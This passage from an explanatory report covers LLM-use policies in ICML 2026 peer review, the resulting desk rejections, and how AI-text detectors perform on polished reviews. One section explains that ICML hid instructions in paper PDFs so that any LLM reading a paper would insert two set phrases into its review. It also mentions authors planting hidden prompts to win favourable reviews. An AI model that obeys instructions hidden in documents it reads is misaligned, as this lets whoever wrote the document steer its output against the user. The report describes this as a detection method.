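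The organisers also used the surveys to decide the details of Policy B. About 70% of respondents said they were likely to use an LLM to polish their reviews, and about 40% said that losing help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. The organisers allowed polishing, knowing that this would make some detection software useless, since a polished review can look generated. Summarising was the fourth most popular use, after polishing, explaining concepts and finding related work. The organisers forbade it because they considered it part of the human assessment they wanted to keep.

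When authors had to choose a policy for their actual submissions, a far smaller share demanded a ban. They required Policy A for 7,041 main-track papers, or 29%, and allowed Policy B for 16,877. With 74 survey replies, chance could shift a figure of 50% by about 11 points either way, too little to explain the difference. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer the survey. Co-authors also had to agree on one choice for each paper, which may have favoured the more flexible option.

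Of the 16,824 reviewers the organisers asked, about half (8,387) accepted either policy, while 5,711 preferred Policy B and 2,726 preferred Policy A. In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, xz-liu, a reviewer whose research interests include applications of LLMs, describes choosing Policy B and thinking it would be dishonest to say that such tools had no place in reviewing.

### How ICML matched papers and reviewers

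The 2,726 reviewers who preferred Policy A could not have reviewed all 7,041 papers that required it. Main-track papers received 3.8 reviews on average, so these papers needed about 27,000 reviews. At the average load of just over five reviews each, the reviewers could supply about 14,000. The organisers had foreseen a possible shortage and added a reciprocity rule. Any reviewer who was also an author of a paper requiring Policy A had to be willing to review under Policy A.

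Suppose a doctoral student and her professor submit a paper and require its reviewers to follow Policy A. The student, who is the paper's reciprocal reviewer, would like to use an LLM to polish her own reviews, but she must be willing to work without one.

If the two authors had allowed Policy B, their paper would still have had a 10% chance of going only to Policy A reviewers. ICML randomly assigned 1,686 such papers to Policy A reviewers only, as part of an experiment on the effects of the two policies. The remaining 15,191 papers could go to any reviewer, so one paper might receive two reviews written with an LLM's help and two without.

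ICML gave each reviewer one policy for all their papers, to keep the instruction simple to follow. Reviewers who accepted either policy had to follow Policy A for all their papers if any paper's authors required it, even though the other authors might have been happy with LLM help. If all their papers allowed Policy B, the organisers chose the policy at random, assigning 1,008 of these reviewers to Policy A and 912 to Policy B.

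As a result, 63% of ICML's reviewers worked under a ban, counting the reviewers of position papers, although only 16% of those asked had preferred one. Apparently everyone who preferred Policy B got it, since the 5,711 reviewers who did and the 912 chosen at random together make up 37% of all reviewers, the share Kim and colleagues report for Policy B. Nearly all the flexible reviewers ended up under Policy A, as did 486 people whom area chairs recruited after reviewing had started and whom ICML did not ask for a preference. Reviewers under Policy A were easier to assign because they could review any paper.

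Each reviewer saw their assigned policy on OpenReview, with a reminder on every paper. ICML did not tell reviewers or area chairs what a paper's authors had chosen, or tell authors which policy their reviewers followed. Reviewers therefore couldn't easily hold an author's choice against a paper, though anyone assigned Policy B could infer that all their papers allowed it.

The two policies applied only to reviewers, so authors who required Policy A got less protection than they might have expected. Area chairs also read papers and write about them, but they received no specific guidance on LLM use. The general duty of confidentiality still applied to them, though an area chair could plausibly have thought that using a privacy-compliant LLM was consistent with it.

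### Where help becomes judgement

Policy B distinguishes between helping reviewers understand a paper and judging it for them. This distinction is hardest to apply to proofs. Reviewers must assess whether a paper's proofs are correct, and ICML notes that checking a paper's claims is often the most time-consuming part of reviewing. A reviewer who asks an LLM why one step of a proof follows from the previous one is asking for clarification, which Policy B allows. If the LLM replies that the step doesn't follow, it has identified a weakness, possibly one serious enough to justify rejection, even though the reviewer's question was allowed.

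Directly asking an LLM to find errors in the proof sounds more like delegating criticism. But Kim and colleagues, who include the program chairs behind the policy, list checking technical correctness among the uses it did not explicitly address. In their survey, 41% of Policy B reviewers reported using an LLM for this.

There is a good argument for letting reviewers use LLMs to look for errors. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that the experimenters had planted, while GPT-4, an LLM from 2023, could find certain flaws. A reviewer who uses an LLM to locate a possible error and then confirms it by hand has still made the judgement, unlike one who copies the LLM's verdict without following the mathematics, though their reviews might read identically. ACL Rolling Review at least makes clear that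 reviewers may use tools for proofs.

Turning notes into prose is another unclear case, and 23% of Policy B reviewers reported it. ICML allowed an LLM to polish a review but not to write one, and its recommended workflow let reviewers write the paper summary as bullet points first. How much the LLM contributes depends on the notes. If a reviewer notes that the paper omits a specific competing method and explains why the comparison matters, the LLM only has to word the point. But an LLM given only "weak experiments" has to make up the reasons, so the criticism is no longer the reviewer's. A workable test would be whether the finished review makes any point missing from the notes.

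Using an LLM to search for related work raises a similar problem, even though Policy B explicitly allowed it. Reviewers could ask an LLM to find earlier papers and identify overlaps with the submission. But ICML also asked them to rate originality, which depends largely on those overlaps. If the LLM reports that a 2024 paper contains the same method, that report nearly determines the rating. Reviewers can still judge originality themselves by reading the 2024 paper, but the policy didn't specifically require them to.

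Policy A had fewer unclear cases, but its exception for inadvertent use created some. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above their results. The exception presumably covers a reviewer who reads one while looking for a paper, but not one who types a follow-up question. Reviewers may use a grammar checker to fix a comma, but many grammar checkers also offer to rewrite whole paragraphs.

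ICML's desk rejections in March 2026 concerned only violations of Policy A, so they did not resolve the unclear cases under Policy B. For 2027, ICLR chose a limited-use rule that makes some of these cases easier to check. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who uses an LLM to generate or edit any part of a review must also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the LLM. Authors never see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs may. They can compare the original assessment with the finished review, and they treat a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation, which could lead to the rejection of all the reviewer's own papers. The rule can't expose someone who hides their LLM use, and it makes honest use more work. ICLR suggests that reviewers consider submitting their original text instead.

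## Detecting LLM use with hidden instructions at ICML 2026

ICML's organisers added an instruction, invisible to human readers, to the PDF files that reviewers downloaded. It instructed any LLM that read the paper to include two particular phrases in its review. If both phrases appeared in a review by someone who had agreed to the no-LLM policy, an LLM had almost certainly read the paper. In March 2026, the organisers rejected 497 papers on this evidence.

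The method comes from *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* by Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025). Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, a co-author, was ICML's scientific integrity chair and led the detection effort there.

### How the watermark works

Authors who hide instructions in a paper to win a good review rely on a weakness of LLMs, which don't reliably separate the text they are asked to read from the instructions they are supposed to follow. The organisers used the same weakness to create a hidden-instruction watermark, in five steps:

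1. They compiled a dictionary of about 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two of these phrases at random.
3. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling an LLM to use both phrases in its review.
4. When the reviews came in, they searched each one automatically for its paper's two phrases.
5. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was simply mentioning it.

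The random draw protects honest reviewers because their reviews can match it only by chance, and organisers can calculate the probability of that without assuming anything about how people write. Rao and colleagues point out that if organisers searched instead for words that LLMs are known to overuse, they would repeatedly accuse any reviewer who naturally writes that way. Human writing also changes over time, partly because people now read so much LLM output, so old reviews are a poor guide to what an honest review looks like.

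### Tests of the method

Rao and colleagues tried three kinds of phrase, one per paper: a citation of an invented publication, made from a random surname and year; a fixed set of opening words, such as "This paper examines the key problem"; and a rare technical term. They hid the instructions in papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and had four LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, review them. They also had other LLMs paraphrase those reviews, and counted how often the same phrases occurred in 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The table gives results for their simplest way of hiding the instruction.

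| Phrase | Possible phrases | LLM reviews containing it | Still there after paraphrasing | Average number found by accident in a 2021 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% | 0.03 |
| Opening words | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% | 0.01 |
| Technical term | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% | 4.6 |

Invented citations worked best, although a reviewer who proofreads carefully may notice that a reference doesn't exist. The technical terms were the 1,000 least common keywords in the ICLR 2024 submissions, but nearly every review from 2021 contained at least one of them. If the organisers of that conference had drawn one term at random for each review and flagged every match, they would have wrongly flagged about 46 reviews as LLM-written.

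A conference checks tens of thousands of reviews, so even a tiny risk of a false positive in each one can add up. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the reviews checked. The usual way to limit it, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk equally among the reviews. For the reviews from 2021 and an overall limit of 5%, each review could have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of a false match. But a review that happens to contain one of the possible citations has a 1 in 109,989 chance of containing the one drawn for it. This is above the limit for each review, so the correction would never allow organisers to flag anyone.

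Rao and colleagues pool the risk instead. Most honest reviews contain none of the possible citations and therefore carry no risk at all. The researchers prove that:

family-wise error rate ≤ total number of possible phrases found in all the honest reviews ÷ number of possible phrases

The 2021 reviews contained about 320 of the possible citations by accident, and 320 divided by 109,989 is about 0.3%. If the result exceeds the organisers' limit, they exclude some reviews or phrases from the test until it is within the limit. The guarantee holds only if they do this before looking up which phrase was drawn for which paper.

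To check that the test could still detect watermarked reviews, the researchers mixed 100 LLM reviews containing watermarks into the 2021 set. Using citations as the watermark and a limit of 1%, they caught all 100 and flagged none of the others. When they lowered the limit to 0.1%, they caught 92. Using technical terms and a limit of 1%, they caught none, because 1,000 possible phrases are too few for such a strict limit.

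These LLMs were old by the time of ICML 2026, so its organisers ran new experiments on leading models shortly before the submission deadline. Shah and colleagues report that most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

### The probability of a false accusation

ICML's dictionary of 170,000 phrases gives about 14.4 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2), so the chance of drawing any given pair for a paper is about 1 in 14.4 billion. Reviewers under the no-LLM policy wrote about 53,000 reviews. If all of these reviews had been honest and each had contained exactly one pair of dictionary phrases by accident, the expected number of false matches would have been about 0.0000037 (53,000 ÷ 14.4 billion).

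The family-wise error rate that ICML reported was 0.0001, about 27 times as high. The formula explains why, because what counts is the number of possible pairs found in the reviews, and a review can easily contain more than one. Two dictionary phrases make one pair, five make ten, and eight make 28. If each review contained eight dictionary phrases, the calculation would be:

53,000 × 28 ÷ 14.4 billion ≈ 0.0001

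Shah and colleagues published the rate without showing how they calculated it, so the figure of eight is an inference. It seems reasonable because the 2021 reviews contained between four and five of only 1,000 technical terms. The true average could be somewhat lower, since a few long reviews with many dictionary phrases would add a disproportionate number of pairs.

The same assumption shows why ICML used two phrases. With one phrase per paper and eight dictionary phrases per review, organisers should expect about 2.5 false matches (53,000 × 8 ÷ 170,000). Requiring a second phrase reduces the chance of even one false match to 1 in 10,000.

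This rate covers only coincidental matches. The proof assumes that the reviewer's text doesn't depend on which phrases the organisers drew, but it does if the reviewer finds the hidden instruction and quotes it. The human check was meant to catch such cases. Organisers also can't tell from a match how much of the review an LLM wrote, or whether the reviewer also read the paper carefully.

### What the test found

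Reviews were due on 12 March 2026. Six days later the organisers announced that they had flagged and deleted 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the no-LLM policy. They also removed 51 of these reviewers from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews, because more than half of each person's reviews had been flagged.

Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. The organisers desk-rejected those 497 papers. The other 108 reviewers had no paper that depended on their reviewing. The first version of the announcement mistakenly linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March.

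The flagged reviews made up 1.5% of those written under the no-LLM policy. According to Kim and colleagues, the same test flagged 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews written under the limited-use policy, or nearly a thousand, and the organisers took no action on them. Reviewers under that policy were allowed to give the paper to an LLM and have it polish their review. An LLM could have inserted the phrases during this permitted use, so a match didn't prove that the reviewer had broken a rule.

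Some of those reviewers had probably let an LLM write the whole review, which their policy also prohibited, but the organisers couldn't tell which ones. They could therefore use this test to punish only the reviewers who had accepted the stricter rule. If a future conference has the same arrangement, reviewers who want to avoid trouble have a good reason to choose the permissive policy, even if they don't intend to use an LLM.

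The test also misses most LLM use. It can detect only cases where an LLM reads the organisers' file and the LLM's wording remains in the submitted review. Shah and colleagues wrote that it may catch only the "most egregious and careless" cases and is not difficult to circumvent. LLMs' failure to follow the hidden instruction explains little of what the test missed. If they followed it 80% of the time, full compliance would have raised the number of flagged reviews from 795 to only about 1,000. In a later anonymous survey, 22.5% of respondents under the no-LLM policy said they had used an LLM, but the test caught fewer than 5% of all reviewers under that policy. Most of the difference must come from uses that leave no watermark.

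Reviewers had also known about the watermark almost from the start. In February an anonymous reviewer reported on Reddit that all the papers they had been assigned contained hidden instructions to use two given phrases. Hundreds of people were still caught, which suggests that many had not heard about the watermark or had not bothered to check.

### Had the reviewers agreed to this?

The organisers defend the penalty mainly on the grounds that the reviewers had promised not to use LLMs. They published both policies on 10 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper deadline, and warned that violations could lead to desk rejection. The warning also appeared in the statement of compliance on every review form, which said that a deviation "can lead to desk rejection of my own submissions".

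ICML never asked the 486 late recruits which policy they preferred, so Shah and colleagues are not quite right to stress that everyone under the no-LLM policy had either chosen it or said that either policy was fine. The late recruits did still have to affirm their compliance on each form. The reciprocity rule also limited the choice of some other reviewers, but they had asked for reviewers who would not use an LLM on their own paper, and it seems fair to expect the same of them.

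The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who studied a paper for a day and then had an LLM with access to the paper's file tidy up the review received the same penalty as one who pasted in a review without reading anything. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the episode as evidence that LLMs let reviewers outsource their judgement without being accountable for it. That may well be true of many of the 51 reviewers who had most of their reviews flagged, but the watermark alone can't prove that any of them did this.

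Ignoring intent and quality makes the rule easier to apply consistently. Otherwise the organisers would have had to decide in 506 cases how much thinking the reviewer had done, with little evidence beyond the review and the reviewer's word. But the penalty bears no relation to the harm. One flagged review was enough for a reviewer to have a paper rejected, and the only penalty reserved for the heaviest users was removal from the reviewer pool.

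### Co-authors who lost their papers

Most machine learning papers have several authors, and a desk rejection affects them all. ICML received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 people, many of whom had more than one paper, so the average submission had at least three authors. If the rejected papers were typical, the decision cost about a thousand or more co-authors a paper because of someone else's review. (Anyone who was a co-author on two of these papers counts twice.)

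Under ICML's ethics rules, reviewers who violate the LLM policy may lose every submission that names them as an author, but the organisers apparently rejected only the papers for which the offender was the designated reciprocal reviewer. An offender with five submissions who was the reciprocal reviewer for one of them would have lost only that one.

There is a reasonable case for rejecting a paper if its nominated reviewer hands the work to an LLM. Each submission takes up several reviews, and the authors nominate one person to review other papers in return. If that person uses an LLM to do the work, the authors have not made the contribution that ICML required for considering their paper. They can still submit it to another conference, although the delay may matter a great deal to a student about to apply for jobs.

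But the co-authors had no proper way to prevent the violation. ICML forbids reviewers to discuss or share their assigned submissions without permission, so a professor couldn't ask to see a student's reviews before the student submitted them. The co-authors could only nominate someone they trusted and remind that person of the rules. ICML's threat to punish all authors for hidden instructions in their own paper is easier to defend on this point, because every author can inspect the paper before submission.

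### Disruption for area chairs

Deleting 795 reviews left gaps that area chairs had to fill quickly, since the discussion between authors and reviewers was due to begin on 24 March, six days after the announcement. Shah and colleagues said they regretted the disruption and had offered help where they could. They also warned that some reviewers might stop responding after their own papers were rejected, which would hurt authors uninvolved in the violations.

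The rejections also wasted honest work. Reviewers had probably written close to 1,900 reviews of the 497 rejected papers, assuming the main-track average of 3.8 per paper. Some of these papers already had a full set of reviews.

*ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (Mao, 2026) reports that ICML desk-rejected one of the 16 papers Mao oversaw because one of its authors had broken the LLM policy while reviewing other papers. Mao was confused that area chairs weren't told which policy applied to each paper. An area chair who suspected that an LLM had written a review therefore couldn't know whether the reviewer had broken a rule, so enforcement depended on the program chairs and their test.

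### No published route of appeal

Under ICML's ethics rules, the program chairs, the integrity chair or the conference's Oversight Committee investigates suspected misconduct. The rules don't describe an appeal process. Neither does the March announcement or ICML's peer-review FAQ, which gives only a general contact form for other questions. Individual authors may have written to the organisers and had a reply, but the conference announced no procedure, deadline or independent body for contesting a rejection. The only safeguard the organisers described was the human check before they acted. In their 26 March update, they thanked reviewers who had written to admit a violation and mentioned no reversed decisions.

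An appeal claiming coincidence would almost certainly fail because the error rate is so low. Other explanations are conceivable. For example, ICML encouraged first-time reviewers to find a mentor to oversee and assist them, and a mentor might have used an LLM without telling the reviewer. Reviewers are responsible for everything they submit, but a reviewer in that position would have a better excuse than most and had no formal way to present it.

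The consequences can also extend beyond one paper. Under its ethics rules, ICML collects the names of people found to have violated its standards and may give them to other conferences, journals or organisations that ask for them when making decisions. The organisers did not say whether they added the 506 reviewers to this list. If they did, the lack of an appeal is a more serious defect than it would seem from the error rate.

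### Reactions to the rejections

The computer scientist Ben Recht ridiculed the whole exercise in an essay that appeared on 24 March, Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026). Recht called the watermark a "sting operation" and the rejections a farce. The policies rested on a survey that 74 people had answered, in his view, and on an arbitrary assignment of reviewers who had no preference. Recht also thought it absurd to speak of protecting trust in a review process that everyone involved already knew to be terrible. (The essay gets some figures wrong, putting ICML's submissions at over 33,000 and, at one point, the rejected papers at 800.)

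The complaint about the survey is a weak objection to the penalty. A small survey may be a poor basis for choosing a policy, but the organisers were enforcing commitments that the reviewers themselves made later. It is harder to answer Recht's broader argument that reviewing becomes more mechanical as organisers add rules and checks, and that people are most tempted to give mechanical work to an LLM. Recht expected reviewers simply to look for watermarks the following year. The organisers had conceded in their announcement that the method was easy to get around, but said they needed to act to show that agreed rules mean something.

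Shah told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support", and that he had hardly seen such strong support for anything in several years of work on peer review. He said people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated reviews without making any effort. Shah helped invent the method and ran the operation, so his estimate of opinion is not neutral, and he offered no survey to support it.

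NeurIPS adopted hidden instructions for its 2026 reviews after Shah shared ICML's methodology with the NeurIPS organisers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected that setting a trap for reviewers presumes bad faith and damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called the method a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review untouched. She thought reviewers get too much of the blame because their failures are the most visible.

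Reviewers can also mistake the organisers' hidden instructions for cheating by authors. Auer found one in the first NeurIPS paper he reviewed, assumed that the authors had put it there to cheat, and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the accusation after finding another instruction in a second paper. The anonymous ICML reviewer had nearly made the same mistake before checking the other papers. On 14 February, two days after reviewing began, ICML added a note to its instructions saying it would not penalise papers whose hidden prompts were meant only to detect LLM use. The note protected innocent authors but did not confirm that the organisers had inserted the prompts. NeurIPS replied individually to reviewers who reported hidden text and told them not to hold it against the paper, which helps only if the reviewer reports it.

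The NeurIPS phrases that The Transmitter quotes include "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper". Human reviewers could easily write either, so the risk of a false accusation depends heavily on how many phrases NeurIPS drew from and how many had to appear together. The NeurIPS organisers declined to discuss the prompts in detail, saying that doing so would make them less effective, so reviewers had no published error rate to compare with ICML's.

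## Using AI-text detectors on reviews

An AI-text detector estimates from the wording alone whether an LLM wrote a text. It can be run on a finished review, whereas a hidden-instruction watermark must be in the PDF before reviewing begins. Outsiders can therefore check a conference's reviews if they are public. ICLR publishes its reviews while authors are still replying to them, and in November 2025 the detection company Pangram scanned them all.

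### How detectors judge wording

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. An LLM writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "The paper is clearly", for example, "written" is very likely and "haunted" is not. To test a review, the detector runs it through an LLM and records the probability of each word given the words before it. The simplest method averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

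average log-likelihood = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word, and n is the number of words. LLMs choose likely words more often than people do, so a high average suggests that an LLM wrote the text.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source detectors of this kind. LogLikelihood averages the log probabilities that an LLM gives to the words in the text. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words with alternatives that an LLM could have chosen in their place. Binoculars compares the probabilities that two related LLMs give to the same words.

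Trained classifiers instead learn to tell human text from AI text by example. Pangram's developers collect human texts and have LLMs write close matches for them, so the classifier has to learn from the wording rather than the topic. They also find human texts that the classifier wrongly labels as AI and train it further on those, a method called "hard-negative mining". Pangram compares the task to identifying an author by the many small choices in each sentence.

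Pangram's EditLens model also learns from human texts that an LLM has edited. The company says that the model scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated) and that the software turns the score into a label such as "Lightly AI-Assisted".

GPTZero is harder to classify. The research group Epoch AI writes that GPTZero relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much that varies across the text. Saha and colleagues describe it as a trained classifier, but note that the company doesn't publish the details.

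Every detector sometimes flags text that complied with the rule (a false positive) and sometimes fails to flag text that broke it (a missed case). Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Pangram tuned version 3.1 of its software to make false positives five times less likely than missed cases.

Whether a flag is a false positive also depends on the conference's rule. If a reviewer writes a review and has an LLM correct the English, a flag is correct under a no-LLM policy but a false positive at a conference that permits polishing.

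### Pangram's scan of ICLR 2026

When ICLR released its reviews in November 2025, authors began sharing bad ones that looked AI-generated. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects several. One reviewer complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because an LLM had failed to read the figures. Another insisted that information was missing when it was there, and the authors withdrew the paper. A third pasted in an LLM's answer, including its introductory remarks.

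These reviews were plainly careless, but a few examples couldn't show how common the problem was. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, publicly offered a bounty for an analysis of all the submissions, and Pangram accepted. Emi (2025) published the results on 18 November in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*. EditLens labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and detected signs of AI use in over half.

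To check for errors, Emi also ran EditLens on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It labelled about 1 in 1,000 of them as lightly edited by AI, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. This is good evidence that EditLens rarely mistakes purely human writing for an LLM's. The test doesn't show how often EditLens labels a human review polished with an LLM as fully AI-generated, because reviewers couldn't yet use ChatGPT to polish their writing.

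Reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores. Emi argued that reviewers must have delegated their judgement to LLMs, because the average scores would have matched those in human reviews if they had only used LLMs to reword their own opinions. That is plausible, since LLMs tend to flatter, but reviewers who use LLMs may also differ from others in ways that affect their scores, such as how well they know the topic. The blog post also mentions earlier analyses that found AI-generated reviews harsher than human ones.

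Emi wrote that the study was not meant to call out individual offenders, since ICLR allowed LLM use, but Pangram put its results for individual papers and reviews on a public website. The reviewers were anonymous at the time, but the OpenReview leak later in the discussion period revealed many of their names, so people could match those reviewers to Pangram's results for their reviews.

### What ICLR did with flagged reviews

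ICLR's program chairs responded on 19 November that they would use detection software to select papers and reviews for a closer look, and would rely on area chairs and senior area chairs to identify the bad ones. For papers, ICLR promised to act only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references, because detectors can produce false positives. The chairs asked authors who had received a review full of such errors to report it confidentially with the evidence.

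The ICLR chairs ran two detectors on every review. They emailed area chairs only about reviews that both detectors had labelled as entirely LLM-generated, and asked them to treat the label as one aspect of the review's quality. In its retrospective, ICLR compares these flags to the usual ones for very short reviews. The chairs didn't want to punish reviewers who had used an LLM to help with the writing but whose judgements were reasonable.

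This approach limits the harm from a false positive, because an area chair who receives a mistaken flag can read the review, find it sensible and disregard the flag. But the approach does little to enforce ICLR's disclosure rule. A reviewer who secretly generated a competent review broke that rule, but an area chair looking for low quality would have had little reason to object.

The retrospective doesn't give the number of flagged reviews or mention any reviewer who had a paper rejected because of a flagged review. It says only that, as in past years, reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for low quality would lose their place in the reviewer pool.

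### Testing detectors on polished reviews

Saha and colleagues studied how detectors treat reviews with different amounts of AI help, which Pangram's check on old reviews could not measure. One of the researchers was Nihar Shah, who led ICML's watermark operation.

They started with 3,499 reviews that people had written for four conferences between 2013 and 2017. They then had LLMs produce reviews of the same papers in four ways:

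- from the paper and the conference's reviewing guidelines
- from the same material plus general advice on how to review well
- from the paper and a short list of key points taken from a human review, which the LLM expanded to about four times its length
- by polishing a human review for grammar, flow and clarity, with instructions to preserve its content and without access to the paper.

They had 50,156 reviews in total, including 2,000 that they disguised with a paraphrasing tool. The table shows the share of reviews that each detector labelled as AI in the harder part of the test, which used various prompts and five LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero also have a "mixed" label, which the table doesn't count as AI.

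| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT | LogLikelihood | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% | 46.0% | 21.6% |
| Generated with added reviewing advice | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% | 40.9% | 22.3% |
| Expanded from key points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% | 30.5% | 14.1% |
| Written by a person, polished by an LLM | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
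| Written by a person | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two commercial detectors were much better at catching generated reviews. Pangram caught 98.3% of those generated without any human opinions, and GPTZero caught 95.8%. Pangram flagged no purely human reviews, while GPTZero flagged 1%. But both labelled about 3% of the polished reviews as AI. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that the LLM had added no new technical content.

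According to the paper's abstract, all the detectors misclassify a "non-trivial fraction" of polished reviews. That seems too strong for Binoculars, which flagged only 0.1% of them and so would lead to few false accusations. However, it missed nearly four in five generated reviews.

A reviewer's risk of being accused despite following the rules also depends on which LLM they use. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as AI, but 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPTZero's rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 9.2% for the open model Qwen 3.

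The researchers also accepted every suggestion from the grammar checker Grammarly on 100 human-written reviews, and Pangram labelled none of them as AI. To imitate a reviewer who writes in another language, they translated English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese with one tool and back into English with another. But Pangram labelled at least 1% of these translated reviews as fully AI-generated for every combination of language and tools.

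An LLM can also add opinions when a reviewer asks it only to polish. One reviewer wrote that some results looked good but that the topic was outside their expertise. The polished version recommended rejecting the paper and added several criticisms. LLMs added opinions more often when the reviewer attached the paper, gave a generous word limit or didn't ask them to preserve the content. Pangram labelled around 20% of such carelessly polished reviews as AI. ICML's limited-use policy allowed reviewers to give the LLM the paper, so this could easily have happened to ICML reviewers who didn't check the result as the conference advised.

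The detectors may have been trained on the human reviews used in the test, so their error rates could be higher in practice. The detectors have also changed since the test, which used Pangram 3.0. When Pangram released version 3.3, it acknowledged that its software had recently labelled some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It has since replaced version 3 with a successor, which it says makes one mistake per 24,000 documents, The Decoder reported. Polished reviews would be a harder test than ordinary documents, so we can't tell from that figure whether the newer software labels them correctly.

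Retraining a detector on reviews doesn't solve the problem either, because organisers can't know in advance which LLMs their reviewers will use. Saha and colleagues trained a classifier on their collection of reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.4% of polished reviews when its training data included text from the same LLMs, but 11.5% of those polished by Qwen 3 when that model was left out of the training.

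### How many reviewers would be falsely accused

Suppose a conference with 75,000 reviews, about as many as ICLR 2026 had, permits polishing and punishes every reviewer whose review a detector labels as AI. If the detector makes mistakes only on polished reviews, the number of false positives is:

75,000 × share of reviews that are polished × error rate on polished reviews

| Share of reviews polished | False positives at 0.1% | False positives at 3% |
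|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 225 |
| 30% | 23 | 675 |
| 70% | 53 | 1,575 |
| 100% | 75 | 2,250 |

Pangram classified roughly 30% of ICLR reviews as somewhere between fully human and fully AI-generated. In ICML's survey before the 2026 conference, about 70% of respondents said they were likely to polish their reviews with an LLM. If 30% to 70% of 75,000 reviews mix human and LLM writing, a detector with a 3% error rate on those reviews could realistically produce 675 to 1,575 false positives.

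The lay summary of *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* warns that even the best detectors could misclassify "thousands" of reviews that follow the rules. At Pangram's misclassification rate of 3.1%, there would be 2,000 such errors only if reviewers used LLMs to polish at least 86% of all reviews. Even hundreds of false accusations would be far too many if each could lead to the rejection of a reviewer's paper.

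The proportion of accusations that are false also rises when fewer reviewers cheat. Suppose reviewers polish 30% of the 75,000 reviews and generate another 10% outright. At its measured rates, Pangram would correctly flag about 7,370 generated reviews and wrongly flag about 700 polished ones, so roughly one accusation in twelve would be false. If the threat of punishment then reduced generated reviews to 2%, Pangram would correctly flag only about 1,470 but still wrongly flag about 700, so nearly a third of the accusations would be false.

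Requiring two detectors to agree, as ICLR did, should reduce false positives, but nobody has published by how much. ICLR didn't name its detectors. If it had used Pangram and GPTZero and their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly flag about 0.1% of polished reviews (3.1% × 3.4%), or 24 reviews if 30% were polished. But both detectors look for typical LLM wording, so they probably make many of the same mistakes, which would put the number between 24 and about 700.

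Some institutions might accept more errors than a conference can. An audit described by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, suggests that organisations set a limit on false positives before choosing a detector, and gives 0.5% of human writing as an example. At a conference with 75,000 human-written reviews, that limit would allow 375 false accusations. Pangram was the only detector in the audit that performed acceptably on the audit's main measures with text from all four LLMs tested.

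### Why a ban is easier to enforce

Organisers enforcing a total ban need to know only whether an LLM produced any of a review's wording. A polishing-only rule lets reviewers use an LLM to improve the language but not to supply the content, so organisers enforcing it need to know who thought of the criticisms. The wording is poor evidence of that, because a review that an LLM only polished can look generated.

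Errors on polished reviews also do less harm under a ban, because labelling a polished review as human only lets a minor violation go unpunished. In the harder test, Pangram labelled 74.7% of polished reviews as human, so a conference that used it to enforce a ban would miss most polishing. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% as human and put most of the rest in its mixed category. It would catch far more polishing, but it would also flag 1% of the reviews that people wrote without help.

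Even Pangram would lead to some false accusations under a ban. The company estimates that its detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human-written texts. At that rate, it would flag seven or eight of 75,000 human-written reviews, and the probability of at least one false positive would be over 99.9%. ICML's watermark also had an error rate of 1 in 10,000, but that was the chance of at least one coincidental match in the whole conference. A conference could reasonably desk-reject a paper because of a watermark match, but it should treat a Pangram flag on a review only as a reason to investigate further.

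The rates for reviews don't apply directly to full papers, such as the position papers that NeurIPS screened with Pangram in 2026. The software checks many passages in a paper, while a review in the Saha test usually fitted into one.

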